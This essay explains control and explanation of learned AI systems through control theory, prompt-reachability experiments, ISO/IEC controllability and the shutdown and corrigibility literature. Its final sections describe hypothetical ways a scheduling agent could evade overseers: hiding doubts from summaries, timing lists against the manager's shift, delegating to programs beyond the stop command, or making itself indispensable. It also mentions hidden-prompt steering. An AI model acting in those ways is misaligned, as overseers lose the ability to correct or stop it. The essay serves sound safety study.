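# How to define control and explanation for complex learned systems

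## Learned systems, and why their control and explanation are in question

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that a training process adjusted to fit data, and less on rules that people wrote. Such programs translate documents, read X-rays, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Almost every use raises questions about control (can the people responsible get the system to do what they want, and stop it when it does something else?) and explanation (can anyone say why it did what it did?). Neither term has an agreed definition, and people who argue over whether advanced systems are "uncontrollable" or "unexplainable" are often answering different questions.

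### From written rules to trained numbers

A programmer decides in advance what an ordinary program should do. If a hospital's booking software prevents two operations from being scheduled in one theatre at the same hour, somebody wrote a line of code to do this. Another programmer can find, read and change that line.

Machines that learned to play checkers were an early exception to this. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described how the game-playing machines of his day worked in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The simplest machine gives a numerical weight to factors such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to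 review its past games, calculates which weights would have best matched the games won rather than those lost or drawn, and plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours the machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it.

Those weights are parameters, the numbers inside a program that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them. In the checkers machine, people still chose the factors, and training only determined how much each should count. A neural network is trained without most of that human guidance. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum (one that replaces any negative sum with zero, for instance) and sends the outcome to the next layer. Training usually begins with random parameters.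 The network produces an output for each example in a batch, and a formula measures how far those outputs are from the desired ones. The training program then uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error. It makes all those small changes at once, moves to the next batch and repeats the procedure many times. Nobody chooses the final values or decides what a given unit should respond to.

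A language model is a large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. They usually then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. In each cycle, the model receives a description of the situation and outputs an action, such as a database query or a message. Software then carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. The loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it.

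Suppose a hospital uses a learned agent to schedule its operating theatres. Each evening the agent books the next day's operations based on surgeons' requests, free beds, staff rotas and expected operating times. During the day it reschedules them when an emergency comes in or an operation overruns. The staff can set its goals, such as fewer cancellations or shorter waits for cancer patients. They can also read its logs, override any booking and switch it off. One Tuesday night the agent moves a hip replacement from Wednesday morning to the following week, and the theatre manager wants to know why.

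### What the parameters leave out

The hospital's engineers may well have every parameter of the agent on their machines. They could print the parameters and replay the calculation that led the agent to move the operation. The manager could not learn what she wants to know from the printout, even though it would be complete and correct.

A toy example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose one part of the scheduler scores the risk that an operation will overrun, using two facts, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the operation repeats an earlier one on the same joint (*a*), and whether the surgeon is new to the procedure (*b*). If the score is 2*a* + *b*, it is easy to interpret, because a repeat operation adds two points whoever operates. Now add an intermediate unit, *h* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), and let the score be 3*h*. The parameter attached to *a* is always 1,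 but a repeat operation adds nothing when the surgeon is experienced and three points when the surgeon is new. The parameter's effect depends on the rest of the network and on the particular case. This is easy to work out by hand with two inputs, but large language models have billions of parameters in many layers, each layer works on the output of the one before, and the units are not labelled with what they represent.

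*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A report of all hundred features and all the weights would be exact, but it would amount to a copy of the model. Reporting only the two most important features would be readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone could have gone the other way. The network could also be rewritten as an enormous tree of "if" statements, but Yampolskiy argues that people would still not understand it, even though they could read it.

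The dilemma is real, but Yampolskiy overstates it. Many explanations between the full copy and the two-feature summary leave out a great deal and still keep what the questioner needs. The theatre manager, for example, may only want to know whether the hip patient would have kept her slot if the forecast of free beds had been higher. The engineers can test that by raising the forecast and running the agent again, without giving her a hundred weights she doesn't need.

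### Wiener's worry and Weizenbaum's

Wiener worried that people would understand their machines too late. He conceded that people may in principle be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build "sooner or later". But that understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, or even generations after, when criticism would be too late to prevent anything. He argued that to ward off disasters, people's understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance.

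Wiener also saw why an off switch does not guarantee control. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he does not sense his body's position. Operators with a working switch but no timely information have the same problem. It can arise even when the machine is not especially fast. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The hospital could fail in the same way. Suppose that after each emergency the agent rebooks forty patients in a second, and that hip patients lose out slightly every time. If this pattern shows up only in the quarterly figures, staff will have had no reason to use the override buttons before then, even though every button works.

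In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum worried about systems whose inner workings no single person or small team could understand. He had in mind the target-selection systems of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers built these over years, using whatever techniques worked, and most of the programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. He contrasted them with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks Mathlab has produced a wrong result must be disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory, which the user can look up. A system assembled from whatever worked has no such theory behind it, so its decisions follow from criteria that nobody knows explicitly. Those criteria also become immune to change, because any substantial modification of a system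 that nobody understands is likely to break it.

Weizenbaum pursued the theme in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which has a chapter titled "Incomprehensible Programs". In another chapter, "Science and the Compulsive Programmer" (Weizenbaum, 1976), he called the programmer the sole lawgiver of a universe, with more absolute authority than any emperor has had, because the program always complies. Yet a patchwork program can follow every instruction exactly while nobody knows what the instructions do together.

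Weizenbaum's military systems were written programs, so a system can be hard to understand without being learned. But someone had a reason for writing each line of a Pentagon patchwork, even if he had since moved to another job, whereas training, not a person, set each of the theatre scheduler's parameters. Wiener had noticed this on a small scale in checkers, where automatic programming left the designer without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions. Weizenbaum's point about immunity to change applies less well to learned systems, because engineers can change a network's behaviour by retraining it without understanding it. The hospital would still have difficulty knowing what else the retraining had changed.

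### "Not yet", "cannot", and the four questions

If the theatre manager gets no answer, she might say that nobody has explained the booking or that nobody can. The first claim describes the inquiry so far, and a better tool or another week might change it. The second covers every possible inquiry, including those nobody has tried, so repeated failures support it only weakly. It needs an argument that all attempts must fail. The same distinction applies to control. If the agent kept rebooking patients after an override because someone had set a permission wrongly, the staff did not control it that night, but correcting the permission may be enough to fix this. Saying that they cannot control it means that no change to its permissions, training, design or staffing would ever be enough. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer that the staff do control the agent from the fact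 that they could.

Yampolskiy holds that some decisions of a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, will never be explainable, even in principle. He and Wiener could both be right, because Yampolskiy asks for an explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, whereas Wiener spoke of eventually comprehending the elements of a machine's behaviour and set no standard of accuracy. Whether they disagree depends on how good an explanation each requires.

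A claim about explanation or control is incomplete unless it specifies for whom, about what, how well and when. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, made much of this argument about understanding. On her account, whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on the context in which people use it and the criteria by which they judge it, not on the system alone. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it daily and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. People may understand a system well enough to rely on it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it. Most users of MACSYMA, a program that solves calculus problems, know nothing about its code, but they ought to be able to catch its mistakes because they know calculus.

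What the person wants explained also matters. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum's views, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how the machine works without knowing why it made a particular move.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats control as a matter of degree. It defines control roughly as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. One group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control, and people who lose control of a detail may still control the larger outcome.

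For the hospital, the four questions come out like this:

| | Explaining the agent | Controlling the agent |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | The patient, the theatre manager, or the engineer who maintains the agent | A surgeon, the night manager, or the hospital's board |
| About what? | One moved operation, or a tendency to move hip replacements | A single booking, or the year's waiting times |
| How well? | Well enough to answer a complaint, or to predict the next change | An override that usually takes effect, or one that always does |
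| When? | Before the patient gets the message, or at an inquiry months later | Within a minute, or by next week |

The claim "the agent is uncontrollable" is therefore too vague to test. The hospital could, on any night, check a narrower claim, such as "the night manager cannot reverse a booking before the ward starts to prepare the wrong patient." That claim could be true even while the board controls the year's waiting times. Equally, every override could work while waiting times drift in a direction nobody wanted.

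### What it means for capability to grow

People who raise either worry tend to predict that the problem will get worse as systems become more capable. Capability here means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete under stated conditions. It differs from permission, since the theatre agent may be able to do far more than the hospital allows.

One widely used measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR uses machine-learning research tasks, a broader set of software-engineering tasks and short jobs on a computer, and runs each model about eight times on each task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current version, which keeps the original method but uses a larger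 set of tasks. On this version, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had one of 320 minutes, though a METR correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks.

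The unit is easy to misread. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails, by definition, about half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, so it is not dependable on them. It may finish such a task in a small fraction of that time, so the horizon does not measure how long the model works unattended.

The measure also has too few hard tasks to assess the newest models well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and even the enlarged set has few that the newest models fail. For a model that passes nearly every task, the measure gives only a lower limit. METR also does not test every model, and it stresses that a horizon has meaning only relative to a defined set of tasks, which in this case is mostly software work. The growth from minutes to hours is too large for these problems to explain, but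 it doesn't show how well an agent would schedule surgeons, beds and emergencies, and the hospital would need a scheduler that gets far more than half its lists right.

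## What a controller needs

Control has several parts, and people who have most of them may still lack one that matters. For example, a scheduler could get nearly every list right without the hospital being in control. The staff might have no say in what counts as a good list, or they might spot a bad one and have no useful way to respond.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues' full definition of control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not "a foregone conclusion". A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states any one of which would do. Somebody who wins the lottery without cheating didn't control the outcome, because they couldn't win reliably. People don't control the sunrise either, even though the sun comes up every morning as they want, because it would come up whatever they did.

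On this account, a controller needs four things. First, it must be able to set and reset goals. If a flu epidemic makes the hospital's one-month limit for cancer patients impossible to meet, for example, the board must be able to choose another limit. Second, it needs a working control loop, in which somebody or something senses the situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the effect. Third, it needs requisite variety, which means enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs its plans. Fourth, its goals must fit with those of the people and machines it relies on wherever the two meet. A delivery company has no reason to mind if a driver wants to learn the guitar in his free time, but the hospital would have reason to mind if its developers had trained the agent to keep cancellations low and the agent did so by booking only simple operations.

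Most writers on AI describe control as something people have over a machine. Chin and colleagues reject this as the basic idea because it leaves out where the goals come from. It also suggests that a controller stands outside whatever she controls, whereas a teacher is part of how her class learns. And control over a thing may not get people what they want. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will stay hungry. On the broader view, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If litigants flood a court with fake evidence made by AI, the court becomes worse at reaching sound verdicts.

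This broader definition fits the case of the hospital's drifting waits. If every override works and hip patients still lose out, the managers control the agent but not the waits. A manager can also control an outcome without controlling the agent. Suppose the agent ignores every override after six in the evening, but the night manager can still make the operation go ahead as she wants by ringing the surgeon and the ward. The definition also covers control over the agent itself, because "the agent stops within a minute of the command" is a goal that the hospital can either achieve reliably or not.

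The definition is only as demanding as the goals people choose. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as plausible and reliable. A board that has missed its one-month limit for years could adopt a six-month limit, meet it with some effort, and count as in control again without treating any patient sooner. The definition also misses harms that nobody set a goal to prevent. If the agent sends patient records to an outside supplier and the board never had a goal about records, the board has not failed at any of its goals. A claim of control in this sense therefore needs to name the goal and who chose it. With a powerful system, people also have good reason to keep asking the older question of what it could do that nobody could stop.

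Watson and Brezovec, social theorists whom Chin and colleagues discuss, reject control more thoroughly. They hold that outsiders can disturb a complex system but never command it, and they recommend observing how it operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions is much of what they mean by control. It also fairly describes how developers train a neural network, since they choose the data and the scoring but not the parameters.

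### Reaching a state, and seeing it

Engineers have exact versions of two parts of the loop, intervening and sensing. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer, set them out around 1960 for linear systems, in which doubling every cause doubles every effect. His tests concern a system's state, a list of numbers that contains everything about the system's past that bears on its future. Let the state *x* have *n* numbers, let *u* be the input that operators choose, and let *y* be the output they see. From one time step to the next, the system follows two equations:

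*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*)

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how inputs push it, and *C* what reaches the operators' screen.

The system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs can take it from the first to the second. After *n* steps, the inputs have added *B* *u*(*n* − 1) + *AB* *u*(*n* − 2) + … + *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* *u*(0) to the state. They can therefore move the state only in directions spanned by the columns of *B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*. By Kalman's test, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B* *AB* … *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, meaning that its columns span *n* independent directions. More steps would add no new directions, because *A*ⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of *A*.

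The system is observable if operators can work out its starting state from the outputs and their own inputs. Subtracting the effect of the inputs leaves *C* *x*(0) from the first output, *CA* *x*(0) from the second, and so on. These equations have a single solution exactly when the matrix made by stacking *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*.

Consider a system with two numbers in its state, where a prime marks the value one step later:

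*x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *u*

*x*₂′ = 2*x*₂

Operators see only *x*₁. In the hospital, *x*₁ could be how many hours cancer patients wait beyond the target, which the manager can adjust through the theatres' overtime. The hidden number *x*₂ could be the extra hours hip patients wait because of a bias in the agent. Suppose engineers retrain the agent every month on its own past bookings, and each retraining doubles the bias.

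Here *A* has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *B* is the column (1, 0). *AB* is also (1, 0), so the columns *B* and *AB* span one direction instead of two, and the controllability test fails. The output row *C* is (1, 0), and *CA* is the same, so the observability test fails too. If the bias starts at one hour and the manager changes nothing, the reading on the screen stays the same while the hip patients' extra wait doubles every month, reaching 1,024 hours, or about six weeks, after ten months. The readings would have been the same if the bias had started at zero, so no analysis of them could have revealed the problem.

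The hospital could change what overtime affects or what the screen shows, and either change repairs only one of the two failures:

| Overtime changes | The screen shows | Controllable? | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer waits only | Cancer waits only | No | No |
| Cancer waits only | The sum of both numbers | No | Yes |
| Both, equally | Cancer waits only | Yes | No |
| Both, equally | The sum of both numbers | Yes | Yes |

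In the second row, the manager can calculate the bias by subtracting her own input from the month's rise in the sum, but she can do nothing about it. In the third row, she could remove a one-hour bias in two months by using enough overtime to cut both waits by four hours and then letting them rise by four hours, but she has no way of knowing that she should. Wiener's patient, who had sound muscles but no sense of his body's position, had the same problem.

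A system can fail the tests without being dangerous. If each retraining halved the bias instead of doubling it, both tests would still fail, but the bias would fade on its own. Engineers call a system stabilisable if every part they cannot steer fades on its own. Even when a system passes, the rank of a matrix does not show how large or expensive the inputs would have to be, or what would happen to patients while the state moves toward its target.

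Controllability in this sense also differs from control as Chin and colleagues define it. The manager in the first row controls cancer waits, because she can keep them on target for as long as she likes, but the system as a whole is not controllable. A system can also be controllable even if nobody is using its inputs to pursue a goal.

### Enough responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby examined how many responses a controller needs. He compared the variety of disturbances that reach a system with the variety of responses available to a regulator. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum for the variety that remains in the outcomes.

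Suppose an emergency leaves the theatres between one and eight hours behind, in whole hours, with each delay equally likely. The night manager can either do nothing or call in a spare team that makes up four hours. Her best policy for making the evenings alike is to do nothing about delays of one to four hours and call the team for longer ones. The theatres then finish one to four hours late, so she has reduced eight possible outcomes to four. She can't reduce them further, because with two responses to eight delays, at least four delays must get the same response, and those four lead to four different outcomes.

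The same calculation often uses bits, which count the yes-or-no answers needed to identify one possibility. Eight equally likely delays have three bits of variety and two responses have at most one, so at least two bits remain, equivalent to four equally likely outcomes. To finish at the same time every night, the manager would need eight responses, such as teams that could make up from zero to seven hours.

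This result assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The assumption holds for the spare team, since taking four hours off eight different delays leaves eight different results. It fails if something absorbs the differences. For example, if the hospital left the last eight hours of the timetable empty, every list would finish within the timetable after any of these delays, and nobody would have to respond.

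The online essay *The Law of Requisite Variety* uses such buffering to argue against the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. It also describes a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. Both cases are sound objections to the slogan, but they don't refute the arithmetic. A buffer breaks the assumption behind the arithmetic, and the bacterium only has to end up in one of many places that are good enough. How much variety a controller needs therefore depends on which outcomes she has reason to tell apart. For example, if a patient only cares whether her operation happens today, finishing one hour late and finishing four hours late may be the same outcome to her.

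Operators can sometimes control a system that has more possible actions than they do, because one response can deal with many bad actions. Closing the agent's access to the booking database, for example, blocks thousands of possible bad bookings at once, because all of them would have gone through the database. People sometimes infer from Ashby's law that such control is impossible, but that would follow only if each bad action needed a different response. Whether each one does depends on the system and on what its operators are trying to prevent.

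A long list of possible responses may overstate what people can do. Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety a system could exercise from the variety it will exercise in practice. The night manager may have phone numbers for eight teams but a budget for only one. Timing is also part of variety. If the agent rebooks forty patients in a second and the manager can review one change a minute, she cannot keep up by responding to each change individually.

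Requisite variety also conflicts with the fourth requirement, alignment. The hospital could allow the agent to make only changes that a surgeon has approved, which would keep it close to the surgeons' wishes but leave it with few responses on a bad night. Letting the agent act without approval would restore those responses but also give it more ways to work against the hospital. People often give up detailed control to keep control of something larger. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to move the whole flock without directing each sheep.

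### What counts as a language model's state

To apply Kalman's ideas to a language model, we first have to define its state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines it as all the text so far. Each step adds one token, a word or piece of a word, from either the user or the model. The model's parameters stay fixed, so they are part of the rule that updates the state rather than the state itself. Unlike a Kalman state, which has a fixed length, this one grows with every token.

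*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures time in conversation turns. Its state is the opening text at first and then the model's latest reply. But in the paper's equations, the next reply depends on every earlier reply and input. The latest reply alone is not a state in Kalman's strict sense, because it leaves out part of what determines the future. The whole transcript would qualify if the model chose its words deterministically, but many models choose them partly at random.

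An agent's state extends beyond the text it has processed. The theatre scheduler's next action also depends on the bed database and the staff rota. If engineers retrain the scheduler every month, its parameters change over time and become part of the state too.

Observability concerns whether someone can work out what state a system is in. For a simple chatbot, an engineer who has the transcript and the parameters can see the whole state, so observability takes almost no work. But it doesn't explain why that state led to the hip patient's booking, which is what the theatre manager wanted to know. People who use a model may not even have observability, since a provider can add instructions to the text that users don't see.

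### How far prompts can steer a model

Bhargava and colleagues call an output reachable from a given text if some prompt makes the model produce it. A model would be fully controllable if every output were reachable from every text, which no experiment could check. They therefore define a statistical version, *k*-ε controllability. A model has this property for a set of texts and target outputs if prompts of at most *k* tokens can produce all but a fraction ε of the targets.

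They tested three models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. The main experiment used 5,000 short passages of 8 to 32 tokens from a collection of Wikipedia articles. In front of each passage they put a prompt of up to ten tokens, and the target was a single token straight after the passage. The model always gave its likeliest token, so chance played no part. Two computer searches looked for prompts that worked, one for prompts of up to three tokens and another for longer ones. The results depended heavily on which token they wanted:

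| Target token | Reached with a prompt of at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | Over 97% of the time, on all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated likeliest | At least 85% of the time, on all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% of the time, on Falcon-7b |

A prompt of four tokens or fewer was enough to make some of the tokens a model had rated least likely its top prediction. Among the targets that the searches reached from the whole ranking, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones.

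These percentages are lower limits. A successful search proves that a prompt exists, but an unsuccessful one may have missed it, so the 54% of targets that Falcon-7b did not produce may include reachable ones. Showing that a target is unreachable requires a proof. Bhargava and colleagues have one for a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which the numbers that represent different tokens affect one another. The layer's output is the sum of contributions from the fixed passage and the prompt. If part of the passage's contribution points in a direction that the target output does not contain, the prompt has to cancel that part. No prompt of *k* tokens can do so if the part is larger than *k*γ, where γ depends on the layer's parameters, the passage and the largest values a prompt token may have. This limit rises in proportion to *k*, so the proof rules out fewer outputs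 as prompts get longer. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for a complete model with many layers.

High reachability can help or harm a model's owner, depending on who steers the model. The search method for the longer prompts came from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce material its developers trained it to withhold. If a few odd words can steer the theatre scheduler, someone who hides them in a referral letter can steer it as well as the night manager can. The model is equally controllable in both cases, but the hospital has control only when the night manager is the one steering.

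Cheng and colleagues studied more realistic requests. They define a model as controllable over a range of outcomes if inputs can produce every outcome in that range from every opening text. A model can meet this definition without doing what its user asks. For example, a model that wrote formal text when asked for casual text, and casual text when asked for formal text, could still be fully controllable, because a user who knew about the reversal could get any result. Cheng and colleagues separately measure how well outcomes match requests, which they call calibration.

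The method treats the model as a black box. The experimenter divides the possible outcomes into *N* bins, draws *m* inputs at random from a chosen set and records which bins the outcomes fall into. If a bin has a probability of at least *p*, the chance that all *m* samples miss it is at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such bin is therefore at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. With ten bins and *p* at 5%, 104 samples bring that chance below 5%. The experimenter repeats this for many opening texts and keeps the outcomes that occurred for every one. With enough openings, this gives a statistical guarantee about which outcomes are reachable from, for example, at least 90% of openings.

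In the main experiment, three small language models wrote stories with a requested formality between 0 and 1, and another neural network scored each story. If the score was off, the model received a message with the requested and actual formality and tried again, for up to five turns. When the first request included no examples, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B followed requests best, with a typical error of 0.09.

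The feedback helped less than one might expect. A good thermostat brings a room closer to the set temperature with each correction, but these models often overshot, going from too casual to too formal. Although the control loop had all its parts, the models did not respond in proportion to the correction.

In a comparison of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, given no examples, larger models could produce a wider range of formality, and this range kept growing with size. Larger models also matched the requested formality more closely, but this improvement came mostly among the smaller models and then levelled off. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality.

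Control also varied from task to task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number, or a string of a given length up to ten, but it followed requests for formality poorly. In image generation, Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects of a named kind on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, drew more objects when they asked for more, but its count was typically off by about three and a half. The image models were worse at placing an object in a given part of the picture, and none gave reliable control over colour saturation.

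These findings are compatible with those of Bhargava and colleagues, who could force unlikely words out of older models with a few tokens. Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best possible prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues sampled ordinary requests. When Cheng and colleagues call a model uncontrollable, they mean that the requests in their sample rarely got every result from most openings. A cleverer request might still succeed, and they had checked by hand that some prompts produce stories at both ends of the formality scale. Their guarantees hold only for the inputs, openings and scoring method of each experiment, and errors by the scoring network would look like failures of control. The language models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the trend with size suggests that larger models would do better on these tasks. The experiments show that control over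 one property of a model's output is poor evidence of control over another.

### The ISO/IEC definition

Organisations that buy or run AI systems need a definition of controllability they can test. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (April 2024), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it as the property that lets an authorised person or another external agent, called the controller, intervene in how an AI system functions. To be controllable, the system must represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change its state.

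These conditions resemble observability and controllability, but they demand much less. Kalman's conditions require operators to be able to work out every number in the state and reach every possible state. Under the specification, a state is a stage or phase of operation, and designers list the ones that matter. For the theatre scheduler, these might be "booking", "waiting for approval" and "suspended". ISO/IEC recommends that each state mean something to the business and last long enough for testers to examine. Qualified staff should be able to observe it, and defined operations should lead into it.

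A short list like this lets a hospital check its control of the scheduler. Its engineers can try the suspend command from every state on the list and time how long it takes. ISO/IEC also tells designers to plan for the handover of control, including the resources it takes and the uncertainty on both sides during it, and to take particular care over irreversible side effects. For example, suspending the scheduler does not help a patient who has already been anaesthetised for the wrong operation.

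A learned system can always have states that are missing from the list because, as ISO/IEC concedes, nobody can determine in advance everything a deep-learning model might output. ISO/IEC classes uncertain states as unsafe. This is a sensible precaution, but staff can apply it only once they realise they don't know what state the system is in. ISO/IEC also presents controllability as valuable for systems that cannot be fully explained, which assumes that people can have some control without a full explanation.

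The definition leaves out goals. ISO/IEC says the definition does not presuppose who or what does the controlling, and neither condition concerns what the controller wants or whether she gets it. The specification adds that control is effective only if it works as intended with acceptable side effects, and it has separate clauses on levels of controllability and on testing. But its term "out of control" covers only an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. The scheduler whose bias doubled every month was in an unsafe state, since ISO/IEC counts any state that leads to unwanted consequences as unsafe. It would not count as out of control, though, because it carried out every instruction the staff gave it.

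The two conditions also concern single instructions, requiring that the system accept an instruction and that its state change as a result. An agent could meet both when staff cancel a booking, then make the same booking again an hour later because the booking still serves its goal.

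## Control over a system that pursues goals

An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal can accept a cancellation and then make the same booking again without malfunctioning, because the cancellation blocked one way to reach the goal but left the goal unchanged. In Kalman's equations, operators choose their inputs freely and the system responds. That assumption can fail here, because the agent's actions can affect the operators and therefore the inputs they choose.

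Suppose developers trained the theatre scheduler to keep cancellations low, and it can predict that the night manager will override a risky list. It could draw up a safer list. It could also send her the risky one five minutes before her shift ends, leave the surgeon's doubts out of the summary she reads, or pass the work to a second program that her stop command doesn't reach. Each of these would reduce overrides. Training that rewards results that overrides tend to spoil is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the agent has no fear of being switched off.

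Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums up the general worry by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a formal version of this worry. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press the button itself. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences, including that it cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent with the opposite preference will press it.

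Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but when he tells it to drop something, it prefers to drop it. A request to shut down may likewise lead an agent to expect bad results from continuing, and the agent may also mind going against the request. Thorstad concludes that the theorem predicts a catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent is badly confused about human wishes or largely unmoved by them.

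He is right that resistance doesn't follow from goal pursuit alone. But in his reply, whether an agent resists depends on its goals, and nobody wrote down the goals of a learned system. The hospital also needs its stop command to work on ordinary nights, when the manager has a weaker reason to use it than an impending catastrophe.

### Corrigibility

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong named the disposition people would want such an agent to have "corrigibility". Carey and Everitt (2023) quote their four-part definition in *Human Control*. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't attempt to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least tell them. It also preserves their ability to correct it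 as it modifies itself or creates new programs. The theatre scheduler would fail the last part if it passed its bookings to a second program that ignored the manager, even if the scheduler itself always stopped at once when told to.

Utility indifference, a method Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the agent a compensating reward when it is shut down, set so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding or seeking the shutdown command. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working, and it may build helpers that ignore the button, because it plans as if the command will never come. A later variant, causal indifference, makes the agent prepare for the command without trying to influence it, but still gives it no reason to keep the human properly informed.

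Soares and colleagues define corrigibility partly by what an agent attempts, which is hard to observe. Carey and Everitt define a related property, shutdown instructability, by the agent's actions and their outcomes. In their model, the agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, the agent responds, and the system either shuts down or doesn't. The outcome has some value *U* to the human, where zero is acceptable. The agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

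*Obedience* requires that if the human requests shutdown, the agent and all its helpers shut down with probability 1. This must hold even for requests the human would never have made, so Carey and Everitt formally set the request to "shut down", regardless of what she would have chosen, and check whether the agent and its helpers shut down. The condition rules out an agent that stops only on the nights when it expected an order, and the second program that keeps running after the scheduler has stopped.

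*Vigilance* is a condition on the human that the agent has to ensure. The human must request shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting the agent continue is worse on average than stopping it. Carey and Everitt calculate that average from what the agent actually does, which makes the condition harder to meet than it sounds. If the scheduler hides surgeons' doubts, a vigilant manager has to treat a clean summary as uninformative. An agent therefore cannot meet the condition by giving the human false confidence.

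*Caution* requires that shutting the agent down leaves the human, on average, at or above the acceptable level. Without this requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, a scheduler that deleted the paper rota would still obey every stop command, but a sensible manager would never give one because there would be no rota to fall back on.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent is beneficial, in the sense that its average value to the human is at least zero. In any situation where stopping is better, the vigilant human asks and the obedient agent stops. The overall result is therefore at least as good as stopping every time, and caution puts a floor under that:

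E[*U*] ≥ E[*U* if always shut down] ≥ 0

This guarantee is weak because it allows terrible nights as long as good ones outweigh them, and because an agent that switches itself off every morning can satisfy it.

The theorem also requires a lot of the human. She must be vigilant with probability 1, so the guarantee fails if the manager might miss even one bad list. Vigilance allows unnecessary shutdowns, so a manager who switched the scheduler off every evening would count as perfectly vigilant, even though she could never use it. Instructability is also a property of the agent and the human together. If the manager retires and her replacement doesn't know what a risky list looks like, the hospital could lose instructability without any change to the agent.

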